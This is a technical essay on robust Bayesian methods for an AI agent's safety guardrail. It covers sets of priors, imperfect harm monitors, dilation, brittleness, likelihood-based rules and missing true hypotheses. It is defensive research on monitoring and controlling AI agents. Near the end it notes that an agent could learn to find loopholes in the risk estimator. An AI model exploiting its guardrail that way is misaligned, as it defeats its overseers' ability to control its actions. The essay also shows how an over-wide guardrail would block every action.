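Suppose the set A of dangerous theories has a base posterior of 0.001, the share of the prior in doubt (ε) is 0.01, the average likelihood is 0.01 and the best likelihood inside A is 0.05. The numerator of the upper posterior is 0.0000099 + 0.0005, and the denominator is 0.0099 + 0.0005. The upper posterior is therefore about 0.049, which is 49 times the base posterior. If the best likelihood outside A is 0.04, the lower posterior is 0.00096, only slightly below the base posterior.

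Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) prove an equivalent formula in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* and credit it to a 1973 paper by Huber. The increase depends on L ÷ m, which is 5 in this example. They explain that trouble arises when this ratio is large, which happens when the data strongly favour something to which the base prior gave little weight. They call this prior-data conflict. They find that without such a conflict, conclusions based on how much the data raised each theory's probability are robust to the choice of prior.

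A prior based on program length gives every long theory very little weight. Suppose the true theory is 100 bits long and the data have ruled out nearly all its rivals. The average likelihood m is then about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the true theory's likelihood. If a dangerous twin has predicted the same observations, L ÷ m is about 10³⁰, and with ε at 0.01, the upper posterior of danger is indistinguishable from 1. To bring it down to 1%, the designer would have to set ε at about 8 × 10⁻³³, which is as small as α had to be for a true theory of that length.

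### Limits on the odds

The trouble arises because Q can put its whole share on one theory that has almost no probability under the base prior. In 1981 the statisticians DeRobertis and Hartigan proposed sets of priors that rule this out by limiting density ratios. In a simple version, each theory's weight can be anywhere from its base value to k times that value, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. As a result, the odds between any two theories differ from the base odds by a factor of at most k.

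Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by its likelihood, which is the same under every prior in the set. The factor k therefore stays the same after any amount of data. The highest posterior odds of danger are simply k times the base odds. The following table applies both kinds of set to the same example, with a total-weight cut-off of 2%:

| Set of priors | Highest posterior of the dangerous theories | Verdict |
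|---|---|---|
| Base prior only | 0.1% | Accept |
| Odds within a factor of 10 | 1.0% | Accept |
| Odds within a factor of 50 | 4.8% | Reject |
| 1% share of any other prior | 4.9% | Reject |

Under the limit on odds, the dangerous twin of a 100-bit theory can't dominate the posterior. If the base prior made the twin a thousand times less probable than the true theory, then with a k of 10 the twin is at most a hundredth as probable, however long the guardrail collects data. Sets defined by limits on the odds are also convenient to compute with. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes such a set as a finite list of inequalities when the list of outcomes is finite.

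But the base prior now matters more. A theory with a base prior of zero stays at zero under every prior in the set. If the designer underrated a dangerous theory by a factor of a million, a k of 10 corrects very little of that. Covering the choice of programming language would also take a very large k. Even if the translators between two languages were only 50 bits long in each direction, k would have to be 2¹⁰⁰ to guarantee that the set included both priors.

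### Counting harmless trials

Peter Walley, a statistician who developed much of the theory of sets of probabilities, asked what someone who knows nothing about the possible outcomes should believe. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) describes two principles behind his answer. Symmetry requires treating the outcomes alike. Embedding requires that the probability of an event not depend on how finely the other possibilities are divided. Equal probabilities violate embedding, because harm gets 1/2 if the outcomes are "harm" and "no harm", but 1/3 if someone splits "no harm" in two.

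Walley proved that only one coherent model satisfies both principles, and it gives every uncertain event a probability range from 0 to 1. That model is useless as a starting point because no amount of data can narrow the range. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model is a compromise that still starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the next outcome, but makes enough other assumptions for data to narrow it.

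The model treats each prior as if it were a record of s imaginary past trials. The number s is fixed, but each prior in the set divides those trials differently between harm and no harm. If h of n real trials caused harm, the probability of harm in the next trial lies between h ÷ (n + s) and (h + s) ÷ (n + s). The upper end comes from the prior that counts all the imaginary trials as harmful. With no harm in n trials, the formula becomes:

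Upper probability of harm = s ÷ (n + s)

| Harmless trials, s = 2 | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 65 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |
| About 2 million | One in a million |

This formula requires no list of theories or programming language, and it shows how little a clean record proves about rare harm. The record is likely to support the figure in the last row only if the true risk is much lower than one in a million. If the risk were exactly one in a million, two million trials would have about an 86% chance of causing harm at least once, which would raise the upper end.

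The model also assumes that every trial carries the same unknown chance of harm, so the designer has to decide which past actions count as trials of the proposed one. A thousand harmless deletions of temporary files are weak evidence about deleting a folder that a payroll job might use, but the formula counts them as a thousand trials if the designer groups both under "deletions".

### Imperfect reports of harm

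The calculation fails if the guardrail can't observe harm perfectly. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful events. If every trial were harmful, 1,000 clean reports in a row would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Under an ordinary prior, that theory would become very improbable within a few reports. But the imprecise Dirichlet model includes priors arbitrarily close to certainty that every trial is harmful. One of these gives the alternatives so little weight that even evidence favoring them by a factor of 10²⁰⁰⁰ has almost no effect. The upper probability of harm therefore stays at 1, even after a million clean reports, because the set always contains a more extreme prior.

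If every trial were harmful, a perfect monitor could never give a clean report. A single clean report would therefore make the likelihood zero at the point where the extreme priors concentrate, which allows the range to narrow. Piatti and colleagues prove that in this model the upper probability of an outcome falls below 1 only after at least one observation that could never occur with that outcome. Their example is a medical test, and the result holds for any error rate above zero, however small. A guardrail's harm signal will almost certainly have some errors.

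Piatti and colleagues examined three ways around the problem, all of which predict the reports instead of the harm. Correctly allowing for the error rate in the prior brings the problem back. Ignoring the error rate at first and correcting for it afterwards can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Treating the reports as perfect does allow learning. They acknowledge that this has given useful results in practice, even though the assumption is hard to justify, and they leave this conflict between theory and practice as an open question.

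Their most promising suggestion is to exclude the most extreme priors, and preliminary experiments indicated that this restores learning. A simple case suggests why a mild restriction may be enough. Suppose there are only two theories, "always harmful" and "never harmful", and no prior in the set gives the first a probability above 0.999999. If the monitor misses 1% of harmful events and gives no false alarms, five reports of no harm bring the upper probability of harm down to about one in 10,000. Piatti and colleagues say the excluded range can be as small as one likes, but they have no principle for choosing its size, so the choice still needs to be justified.

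### Evidence that widens the range

With a set of priors, new information can also widen the range of conclusions, no matter what the information turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in depth in 1993. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) illustrates it with a puzzle about three prisoners, one of whom will receive parole. The same puzzle can be written with servers instead of prisoners.

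One of three servers holds the only copy of the payroll records, and each is equally likely to hold it. An agent proposes to wipe server 1. The probability of harm is 1/3, so the guardrail accepts if C is 0.4. Suppose instead that the guardrail first asks an inventory tool to name a server other than server 1 that does not hold the records. The tool never makes mistakes, and it names server 2.

If the records are on server 3, the tool had to name server 2. If they are on server 1, it could have named either, and nobody knows how it chooses. Let q be the probability that it names server 2 in that case. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the records are on server 1 is now q ÷ (1 + q). Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, this probability can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If the tool had named server 3, the range would have been the same. So the guardrail accepts the action if it doesn't ask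 the tool and rejects the action if it does, regardless of the answer.

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives a more severe case, a two-coin example in which a probability of exactly 1/2 widens to a range from 0 to 1 whichever way the observed coin lands.

No single value of q makes both possible answers alarming. The upper end of 1/2 requires q = 1 if the tool names server 2, but q = 0 if it names server 3. After either answer, the guardrail assumes the value of q that makes that answer most alarming.

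Gong and Meng reply that dilation depends on the updating rule and on a relation the model leaves unspecified, here the tool's habit. They compare two other rules that avoid dilation in this puzzle. After either answer, Dempster's rule raises the probability to exactly 1/2, and the geometric rule lowers it to 0. Both are worse because they expose anyone who follows them to a sure loss. Someone who follows Dempster's rule would sell, for 0.40, a ticket that pays 1 if the records are on server 1. After either answer, they would buy it back for 0.45, for a certain loss of 0.05.

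*Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) proves that a method can't be valid if its ranges narrow whatever the data show. Validity here concerns the method's reliability in repeated use. Other researchers see dilation as a reason to look for different updating rules, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores rules that allow the range to narrow. But Gong and Meng's example suggests caution about any rule chosen mainly because it gives tidier answers.

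Finding out how the tool behaves would be more useful for a guardrail. If tests show that q is between 0.4 and 0.6, the harm probability is at most 0.375 after either answer, so the action passes. The guardrail could also judge the whole plan before asking. The plan "ask the tool, then wipe server 1 whatever it says" has a harm probability of 1/3 for every value of q.

### Slightly different theories

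In all these examples, the theories stay fixed and only their weights vary. Owhadi and colleagues also allowed small changes in the theories and found that the conclusions could then change completely, which they call brittleness.

In their example, a statistician estimates the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 from a single measurement close to 1/2. The theories range from those in which the quantity is usually near 0 to those in which it is usually near 1, and all have equal priors. The estimate is 1/2 both before and after the measurement. They then alter every theory except the top 0.1% by reducing the probability density in a narrow gap around 1/2 to a billionth of its former value. The gap can be arbitrarily narrow, so the altered theories make almost the same predictions as the originals about every event. But if the measurement is precise enough to fall within the gap, it was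 almost impossible under all the altered theories. Nearly all the posterior probability then moves to the unaltered ones, and the estimate jumps to almost 1. Leaving the bottom 0.1% unaltered instead would bring the estimate close to 0.

A detailed log could have the same effect on a guardrail. Any particular log of thirty entries, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, has a probability of about one in a billion. Changing every safe theory by one part in a billion could therefore make that log impossible under all of them, leaving only dangerous theories.

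Limiting how much the theories can disagree about the data helps, but it also limits learning. Owhadi and colleagues consider the probability that a quantity exceeds 0.75, when all the priors agree only that its average is expected to be 0.375. Before any data, the upper probability is 0.5. They then require every theory's probability for the data to stay within some factor of a reference value:

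| Largest factor above or below the reference | Upper probability after the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

With a factor of 1, every theory gives the data the same probability, so the data can't be evidence for one over another. With larger factors, the data can distinguish between theories, but the worst prior can also move further. If the limit applies to each measurement separately, the effect accumulates. By the paper's formula, a tolerance of 1% per measurement raises the upper probability to 0.88 after 100 measurements.

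One objection is that someone could construct these alarming theories only after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a robust Bayesian analysis always depends on the data. Huber's formula also depends on the data, since it puts the whole contaminating share on whichever dangerous theory fits best. Another objection is that the altered theories look unrealistic. Owhadi and colleagues reply that such instabilities are not isolated and become more numerous with more data and more complex systems.

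Other replies limit the scope of the result. Owhadi and colleagues themselves exempt problems with a finite list of possible outcomes, and problems in which all but a finite number of the true distribution's features are known. They also suggest using coarser models, and they accept that the worst case for one particular dataset isn't the only measure of robustness. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that posteriors are stable under small changes and explains why this is compatible with brittleness. For fixed data, a small enough change has little effect on the posterior, but brittleness appears when the size of the change is fixed and the data become ever more precise.

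A prior based on program length also gives some protection. An altered theory that excludes exactly the log that occurred has to specify that log, and describing thirty unpredictable entries takes about thirty bits, so each altered theory starts with about a billionth of the original's prior. The danger returns if the set of priors is wide enough to cancel that penalty, as the set of contaminated priors is when Q is unrestricted.

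### When the guardrail takes the upper end

Imperfect reports, dilation and brittleness can all push the upper end towards 1. A guardrail that acts on the upper end will then block safe actions, which is a less dangerous error than allowing harmful ones. But if the upper end is close to 1 for every action, the guardrail can't distinguish risky actions from routine ones and would reject them all, including the agent's fallback.

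The harm probability under the true theory can also exceed the upper end. If the set contains a prior that a well-informed person would accept, the highest average harm probability is only guaranteed to be at least as high as that person's own estimate. In the committee example, the upper end was 11.8%, but the dissenter, who might be right, put the risk at 80%.

The remedies all make the set of priors smaller, by excluding near-certainty, limiting the odds or using less detailed observations. Each requires a judgement about which priors are reasonable, which data on harmless actions can't settle. The width of the set is in effect another plausibility cut-off, though people may find it easier to agree on a width than on a single prior. Two experts who can't agree whether a danger has a prior of one in a thousand or one in five thousand may both accept that the odds are within a factor of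 ten of some figure.

Unlike a single average harm probability, a range also shows when the prior matters. If an action passes at the upper end, the designer's choice of prior within the set doesn't affect the verdict. If it passes at the lower end but fails at the upper end, the evidence isn't enough to settle the verdict, and the guardrail can ask a person or look for a safe test.

### Recent designs

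A few recent systems use sets of distributions in this way. The closest to a worst-case guardrail comes from Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a design for controlling high-impact AI services. It calculates the risk of each possible response over a set of posteriors and permits only responses whose highest risk is below a ceiling. By default, the set consists of a calibrated posterior mixed with a share ε of any other posterior. The highest risk then has a simple formula:

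Highest risk = (1 − ε) × average loss + ε × largest possible loss

Here the loss runs from 0 to 1. If a response has an average loss of 0.001 but could cause a loss of 1, and ε is 0.01, its highest risk is about 1.1%. The contaminated prior gave 4.9% with similar numbers because the worst theory also gained weight by fitting the data well. This design adds the contamination after the data, so its effect can't grow in that way. But any response that could conceivably cause a loss of 1 has a highest risk of at least ε, however strong the evidence that it is safe. If the ceiling on risk is below ε, the rule can never permit such a response.

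Eslamimehr proves that a larger ε can only make the rule stricter. The accompanying experiment compared ten language models' responses to 84 prompts each, but didn't measure how many harmful or harmless requests the rule itself would block. Several of the services needed for live operation are specified in the design but haven't been deployed.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) applies credal sets to a language model's answers. Several small trained add-ons to the same model each produce probabilities, which together define a credal set. The system commits to an answer only if no distribution in the set could give another answer a higher probability. The decision rule has no threshold to set, but how readily the system commits depends on how much the add-ons differ. When they agree, it picks the most probable answer, so it does not protect against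 an error they all share.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) concerns agents that choose actions by comparing each action's lowest expected result across a set of models. The method extends ordinary credal sets: it pairs each model's probabilities with a number called an offset.

Credal sets have served a different purpose in regulation. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator who can't inspect AI models and sees only evidence of how they behave. Providers pay a fee to enter the market, and what they can earn depends on that evidence. The regulator wants every compliant provider to enter and every non-compliant one to stay out. Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the evidence distributions that count as non-compliant form a credal set.

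This is because providers can mix models. Suppose the rules require the risk of each of two harms to be below 10%. One model has a 15% risk of the first harm and no risk of the second, and another has the reverse. Both break the rules, but a provider that chooses between them by coin toss has a 7.5% risk of each harm and complies. To stop this, the regulator can treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, but some providers with models that comply on their own will then stay out too. The credal set here describes which providers the regulator wants to exclude, so the theorem doesn't help a guardrail decide which theories are plausible.

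## Keeping every hypothesis the data have not ruled out

Under the alpha and beta rules, a theory can drop out of the plausible set just because its prior was low, even if it predicted every observation as well as its rivals. Other rules depend mainly on how well a theory fits the data, so a theory stays in the set until the evidence counts against it, even if its prior was low.

### Comparing each theory with the best one

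The simplest of these rules uses relative likelihood, which is a theory's likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any theory under consideration:

Keep τ if P(D | τ) ÷ [the highest P(D | τ′) of any theory τ′] ≥ r

Here r is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, and no prior appears in the formula. In the folder example, the ten quiet days give these values:

| Theory | Relative likelihood | Kept at r = 0.05? | Harm probability of deleting the folder |
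|---|---|---|---|
| Disused | 1 | Yes | 0.001 |
| Monthly | 0.67 | Yes | 0.2 |
| Busy | 0.001 | No | 0.9 |
| Tripwire | 1 | Yes | 1 |

"Tripwire" agrees with "disused" about every entry in the log, so it fits perfectly and no choice of r removes it.

Walley and Moral (1999), in *Upper probabilities based only on the likelihood function*, showed how to derive upper and lower probabilities from likelihoods alone when the list of possibilities is finite. Their rules never expose anyone to a sure loss. If every theory gives the data the same likelihood, the bounds are vacuous, so the probability of an event could be anything from 0 to 1. It is reasonable to report this range for a choice between "disused" and "tripwire", but a guardrail that acts on the upper probability will block the deletion.

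A hard cut-off also discards information. At r = 0.05, a theory with a relative likelihood of 0.051 counts as much as the best theory, while one at 0.049 doesn't count at all. Cattaneo's *Fuzzy Probabilities Based on the Likelihood Function* instead treats the likelihood as a graded measure of how plausible each model is and carries the grades through to the conclusion. A guardrail still has to turn those grades into a yes-or-no decision.

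The value of r is hard to choose. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fair coin that lands heads six times in ten. The best-fitting theory puts the chance of heads at 0.6. With r at 0.9, the plausible set runs from about 0.53 to 0.67 and excludes the true value of 0.5, because that value's relative likelihood is only 0.82. With r at 0.1, the set runs from about 0.27 to 0.87, which includes the true value but leaves the chance of heads very uncertain.

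Under standard theory, with plenty of data and a single unknown quantity, the set will contain the truth only about a third of the time if the cut-off r is 0.9, and about 95% of the time if r is 0.15. Keeping the 95% requires lowering r to about 0.0001 with ten unknown quantities and about 10⁻²⁷ with a hundred. The more freedom the hypotheses have, the more closely the best one can fit chance variation in the data, and the worse the true one fits by comparison.

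In the extreme case, the list includes theories that specify the whole log in advance. The true theory gives a log of thirty unpredictable entries a probability of about one in a billion, while a theory that happens to list exactly those entries gives it a probability of 1. The true theory's relative likelihood is then about one in a billion, and thirty more entries would reduce it to about one in a billion billion. Relative likelihood works well for short lists of simple theories, but it can exclude the true theory when the list includes many theories this detailed.

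### Discarding priors that fit badly

The same test can also apply to priors. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) model people who learn from experience but aren't confident in any one set of probabilities. In their model, a theory includes a prior and an account of how each observation arose. A person keeps a theory if the probability it gave to the data is at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability any theory gave. The person repeats the test after every observation, so a discarded theory can return if later data fit it better.

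One of their examples uses a series of urns with five balls each. A coin toss at the start decides the colour of one ball, which is the same in every urn. Someone else chooses the other four before each draw, and the learner knows only that at least one of these is black and at least one is white. After five draws, three of them black, a learner with a cut-off of 0.1 puts the probability that the coin ball is black between 0.4 and 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.001, the range widens between the fifth draw and the twentieth, because a longer record allows more interpretations of which colours the other four balls were in each urn, and it narrows again only in larger samples.

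This rule helps with the imperfect monitor, whose clean reports could never overcome the most extreme priors. Suppose again that the two theories are "always harmful" and "never harmful", and that a monitor that misses 1% of harmful events gives five clean reports. Those reports were very unlikely under a prior that puts nearly all its probability on "always harmful". With a cut-off of 0.1, the rule discards every prior that gave "always harmful" a probability above 90%, and the upper probability of harm drops to about one in a billion. Piatti and colleagues had no principle for deciding which extreme priors to exclude, whereas this rule excludes those that fit the data poorly.

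A cut-off doesn't help with the inventory tool, whose answer raised the alarm whichever server it named. The most alarming assumption about how the tool behaves also makes its answer most likely, so even the strictest cut-off keeps that assumption.

### Neural networks selected by fit

Löhr and colleagues apply relative likelihood to neural networks, where nobody can list all the possible theories. They use twenty networks to represent the full set. They train one as well as they can and treat it as the best theory, then stop training each of the others early, when its relative likelihood reaches a set level between r and 1. To make the networks differ, they start each one almost certain of a particular label, with every label covered by at least one network. For a new case, the lowest and highest probabilities that any network gives to each label define a credal set.

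They tested this on data that many people had labelled, so that the distribution of human answers could serve as the true probabilities. ChaosNLI contains pairs of sentences, each with 100 judgements about whether one sentence follows from the other. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, with about 51 labels for each test image. QualityMRI contains 310 medical scans that radiologists had rated for quality. In the table, coverage is the share of test cases in which the credal set contained the distribution of human answers, and width is the average gap between the highest and lowest probability for a label.

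| r | ChaosNLI coverage | ChaosNLI width | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 width | QualityMRI coverage | QualityMRI width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.24 | 50% | 0.05 | 50% | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.37 | 58% | 0.11 | 61% | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 71% | 0.64 | 68% | 0.18 | 75% | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.69 | 75% | 0.23 | 80% | 0.74 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Only r = 0 covered every case, and at that setting the ranges run from 0 to 1 and contain no information. The sets did cover more cases than those of rival methods, none of which covered more than 45% of the ChaosNLI cases. But the same r gave different coverage on different data, so a designer can't tell from the cut-off how much protection it will give.

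Wide sets also made the system worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Löhr and colleagues measured how often the system was less certain about an image from another collection than about a CIFAR-10 image, with 50% being chance. For pictures of house numbers, the score was 95% at r = 1 and 58% at r = 0.2. If the networks' predictions differ on every image, it is harder to use those differences to pick out the unfamiliar ones.

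The cut-off in these experiments also seems far looser than the definition suggests. At r = 0.2, the weakest network classified only 49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against about 94% for the best. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a network that gave each correct label a probability 0.1% lower than the best network did would have a relative likelihood of about 10⁻²² over the whole set. A network as poor as the weakest one could pass only if the cut-off applied to the average image rather than the whole dataset. That looser cut-off may be a sensible way to get varied networks, but a guarantee for the strict rule wouldn't apply to it.

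Three papers from 2026 build on the method. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* aims to compute the ranges with less computation while keeping the same meaning of "plausible". *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* applies the method to Vision Transformers, a type of image classifier, in tests where the system may decline to answer. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* uses such sets to make cautious decisions, which is the closest of the three uses to a guardrail's job.

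### Comparing each theory with its own prior

Another rule keeps a prior but asks only whether the data have lowered it too far:

Keep τ if P(τ | D) > δ × P(τ)

With δ at 0.01, a theory stays in the set until its posterior falls to a hundredth of its prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior divided by the prior equals the theory's likelihood divided by the prior-weighted average likelihood of all theories. Relative likelihood divides by the highest likelihood instead. The average can't exceed the highest, so the posterior-to-prior test is more lenient at the same threshold. In the folder example, the posterior-to-prior ratio is 1.25 for "disused" and "tripwire", 0.83 for "monthly" and 0.0012 for "busy".

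The rule's guarantee follows almost directly from the stock-price argument behind the alpha rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior stays above δ times its prior at every moment. This is the condition for staying in the set, so with the same probability the true theory is always in the set, and the limit on harm follows as before.

The designer doesn't need to know the true theory's prior, because this rule compares each theory with its own prior. For a true theory 100 bits long, the alpha rule needed an α below 8 × 10⁻³³ to give 99% assurance. This rule gives the same assurance with δ set at 0.01, whatever the true theory's length, provided its prior is above zero.

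In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) use this ratio to build a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for a sample size fixed in advance. If an analyst recalculates it after every observation and stops when the result looks good, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence gives a set after each observation, and with 95% probability all of these sets contain the true value. A guardrail needs this stronger property because it uses its theories before every action. Robbins, Darling, Siegmund and Lai laid the foundations of the subject, and *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) derives similar sets from betting.

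Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate the method with an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red, from which someone draws without putting the balls back. After 61 draws, the 95% sets for the numbers of green and red balls no longer overlapped, so the person could conclude that most of the balls were green. They could have checked after every draw, and permanently ruled out any number once it left its set, without weakening that conclusion. Likewise, a guardrail could permanently drop a theory the first time it fails the test and keep the same guarantee.

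A poor prior makes these sets wider but doesn't invalidate them. If the true theory has a low prior, the average likelihood stays low for a while, and bad theories pass the test more easily. Suppose each observation halves a rival's probability relative to the truth, and δ is 0.01. The rival is excluded after at most ten observations if the truth has a prior of 0.1, but this can take 107 observations if the truth is 100 bits long and so has a prior of 2^-100. The penalty is mild, provided the observations distinguish the two theories.

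The rule also depends much less on how a designer divides up theories. If the designer splits a theory into a thousand equal variants with identical predictions, each has a thousandth of the prior and a thousandth of the posterior, so the ratio of posterior to prior doesn't change. If the variants make different predictions, their ratios average out to the original's, so at least one variant has a ratio as high as the original's. For example, "Monthly" has a ratio of 0.83. Of the thirty daily theories that could replace it, ten have a ratio of 0 and twenty have a ratio of 1.25. The alpha rule at 0.05 dropped all thirty of those theories.

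Splitting a dangerous theory into many smaller ones cannot make the rule exclude more than δ of the posterior in total, because each excluded theory has a posterior of at most δ times its prior, and the priors add up to 1. But how the theories are divided can still change the verdict. In the case where the company could restore the folder unless the payroll job ran within four days, four of the daily theories made harm certain. All four stay in the set, so the worst plausible harm probability is 1, whereas it was 0.2 when "monthly" was a single theory.

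### Models that a test could not tell apart

Economists face a similar choice when they advise a planner who has one working model and suspects it is slightly wrong. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, look for decisions that do well under a set of models close to the working one. They choose the size of the set by asking how easily a statistical test could distinguish its members from the working model.

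The detection-error probability measures how hard it is to tell two models apart with a fixed amount of data. An analyst picks whichever model gives the data the higher likelihood, and the detection-error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one, averaged over the cases where each model is true. At 0.5, the test is no better than a coin toss. Near 0, the data would almost always rule out the wrong model, so the planner has little reason to worry about it.

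QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on work that Barillas, Hansen and Sargent published in 2009, gives a worked example. In the working model, US consumption grows by an average of 0.495% a quarter, with random shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.5%. The alternative shifts the average shock by w standard deviations. With T quarters of data, the formula is:

Detection-error probability = Φ(−|w| × √T ÷ 2)

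Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With 235 quarters of data (nearly sixty years) and a detection-error probability of 0.10, meaning a 10% chance of confusing the two models, w is −0.167. Growth then averages about 0.41% a quarter under the alternative model instead of 0.495%. After another sixty years, consumption would be about 18% lower under the alternative. In the lecture's calculation, removing this doubt is worth about 8.7% of consumption to a cautious consumer, while removing the ordinary ups and downs is worth only 0.25%.

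A detection-error probability also means the same thing in different problems. In the lecture, economists' usual parameter for caution has to be 34 in one growth model and 168 in another to match a detection-error probability of 0.10. A guardrail's designer could state one error rate for many tasks instead of finding a new α for each.

Suppose the working theory is that an action is always harmless, and each rival theory gives it some fixed risk of harm. After 1,000 harmless trials, a cut-off of 0.10 keeps every rival with a risk of up to 0.16%. The imprecise Dirichlet model gave an upper probability of 0.2% for the same record. The two methods start from very different ideas, so their near agreement is encouraging. Both assume that the risk is the same in every trial, and the growth example likewise assumes the same shift in every quarter. The "tripwire" hypothesis breaks that assumption.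 No test on the access log could distinguish it from "disused" better than chance, so its detection-error probability would stay at 0.5 however long the log grew.

### Far-fetched theories that fit perfectly

Before any data arrive, all of these rules keep every theory, because every theory has the same relative likelihood and a posterior equal to its prior, and no test can tell any two apart. The alpha set never holds more than 1/α theories, but a set based on fit can be infinite and can stay infinite however much data the guardrail collects.

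The extra theories include a version of "tripwire" for every untried action, and even a long clean record gives little protection against such theories. A thousand harmless deletions fit the theory that all deletions are harmless, but they fit just as well the theory that the next one wipes the server, or that the two-thousandth does, and so on without end. A prior based on program length gives each of these theories a positive probability, so the posterior-to-prior rule keeps them all for as long as it keeps the true theory.

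The worst plausible harm probability is then 1 for every action, so the guardrail rejects every action, including stopping, at any harm threshold below 1. Its guarantee is still correct, since an agent that never acts never exceeds the risk limit. The urn sets could shrink to a useful size because every theory was a count of coloured balls, and each draw was evidence about all the counts. In a rich enough list of theories, most differ only about things that haven't happened yet, so existing data can't distinguish between them.

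A guardrail should not ignore a theory just because the data can't distinguish it from a simpler one, since some of these theories matter a great deal. For example, no data can separate "harm has occurred" from "the equipment has recorded harm" while the equipment works. Bengio and colleagues warn that the right theory shouldn't be expected to be favored over the others even if the records contain no mistakes.

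So the guardrail has to keep both theories from the start. Suppose "harm has occurred" takes twenty more bits to write than "the equipment has recorded harm", because it has to describe harm in the world and not just a reading. Its prior is about a million times smaller. The alpha rule keeps the "harm has occurred" theory only if α is below about one in a million. The posterior-to-prior rule keeps it at any δ below 1 until the equipment fails or the data count against both theories.

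The hypotheses "harm has occurred" and "tripwire" each agree with a simpler rival about everything so far and disagree with it about something that hasn't happened. People want the guardrail to take one seriously and dismiss the other, but fit to the data gives no reason to treat them differently.

### What the prior still has to do

Poor fit to past data can rule out a theory, but only a low prior can rule out one that fits well. One way to use both tests is to consider only theories whose prior is at least some minimum, and then keep those whose posterior is more than δ times their prior. If the true theory's prior meets the minimum, it stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is also finite. For example, if the minimum is 0.001, at most 1,000 theories can meet it.

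This combination is never more cautious than an alpha rule that relies on the same minimum prior. Every theory it keeps has a posterior above δ times that minimum, so it passes the alpha test with α set to that product. The combination can be much less cautious. Suppose the limit is 100 bits, δ is 0.01, and the true theory is 80 bits long and holds half of the posterior. The alpha rule keeps pessimistic twins up to about 105 bits longer than the true theory, while the combined rule keeps only those up to 20 bits longer, so it blocks far fewer new events.

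The combined rule can exclude the truth if the limit is too low. It would permanently exclude a true theory of 101 bits, however well that theory predicts, whereas the alpha rule would still keep it with a probability of at least 98%. A cautious designer might therefore raise the limit to 1,000 bits. The combined rule would then keep twins up to 920 bits longer than an 80-bit truth. The alpha rule would keep twins up to about 1,005 bits longer, so the combined rule would lose most of its advantage.

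A length limit can't separate useful warnings from useless ones either. In the examples here, "tripwire" is ten bits longer than its harmless rival, and "harm has occurred" is twenty bits longer than its own. If the two rivals are equally long, any limit that admits "harm has occurred", the theory people want, also admits "tripwire". To keep "harm has occurred" and exclude "tripwire", the designer needs a prior that reflects what people know about servers and recording equipment, as well as each theory's length.

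## When none of the hypotheses is true

A better prior can rank the theories on the guardrail's list more sensibly, but it can't help if the true theory isn't on the list. All the guarantees so far rely on realizability, the assumption that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The slot-machine simulation was built to satisfy this assumption, but it is almost certainly false for an agent that works on servers and among people in the real world.

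### Why the true theory is probably missing

A theory that was exactly true of the folder example would give the right probability for every entry in the access log. Those probabilities depend on the payroll staff, the company's other software and the state of the hardware. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that any family of theories that includes an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the physical world is far more computationally complex than any agent in it. A prior over all computer programs includes such a description, if a program can describe the world at all. But no machine can calculate the posteriors, so a working guardrail needs a much smaller set of theories.

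The guardrail is also part of the world it predicts. Its verdicts affect what the agent does next, and the agent may learn from them. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A true theory of such an agent would have to include a model of the guardrail. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this problem irreflexivity: a system can't specify a hypothesis more complex than itself, so it can't have a perfect model of a world that contains it.

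*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some set, but a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the set may not belong to it. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural set that contains the strategies that learn to do well against it, and it remains open.

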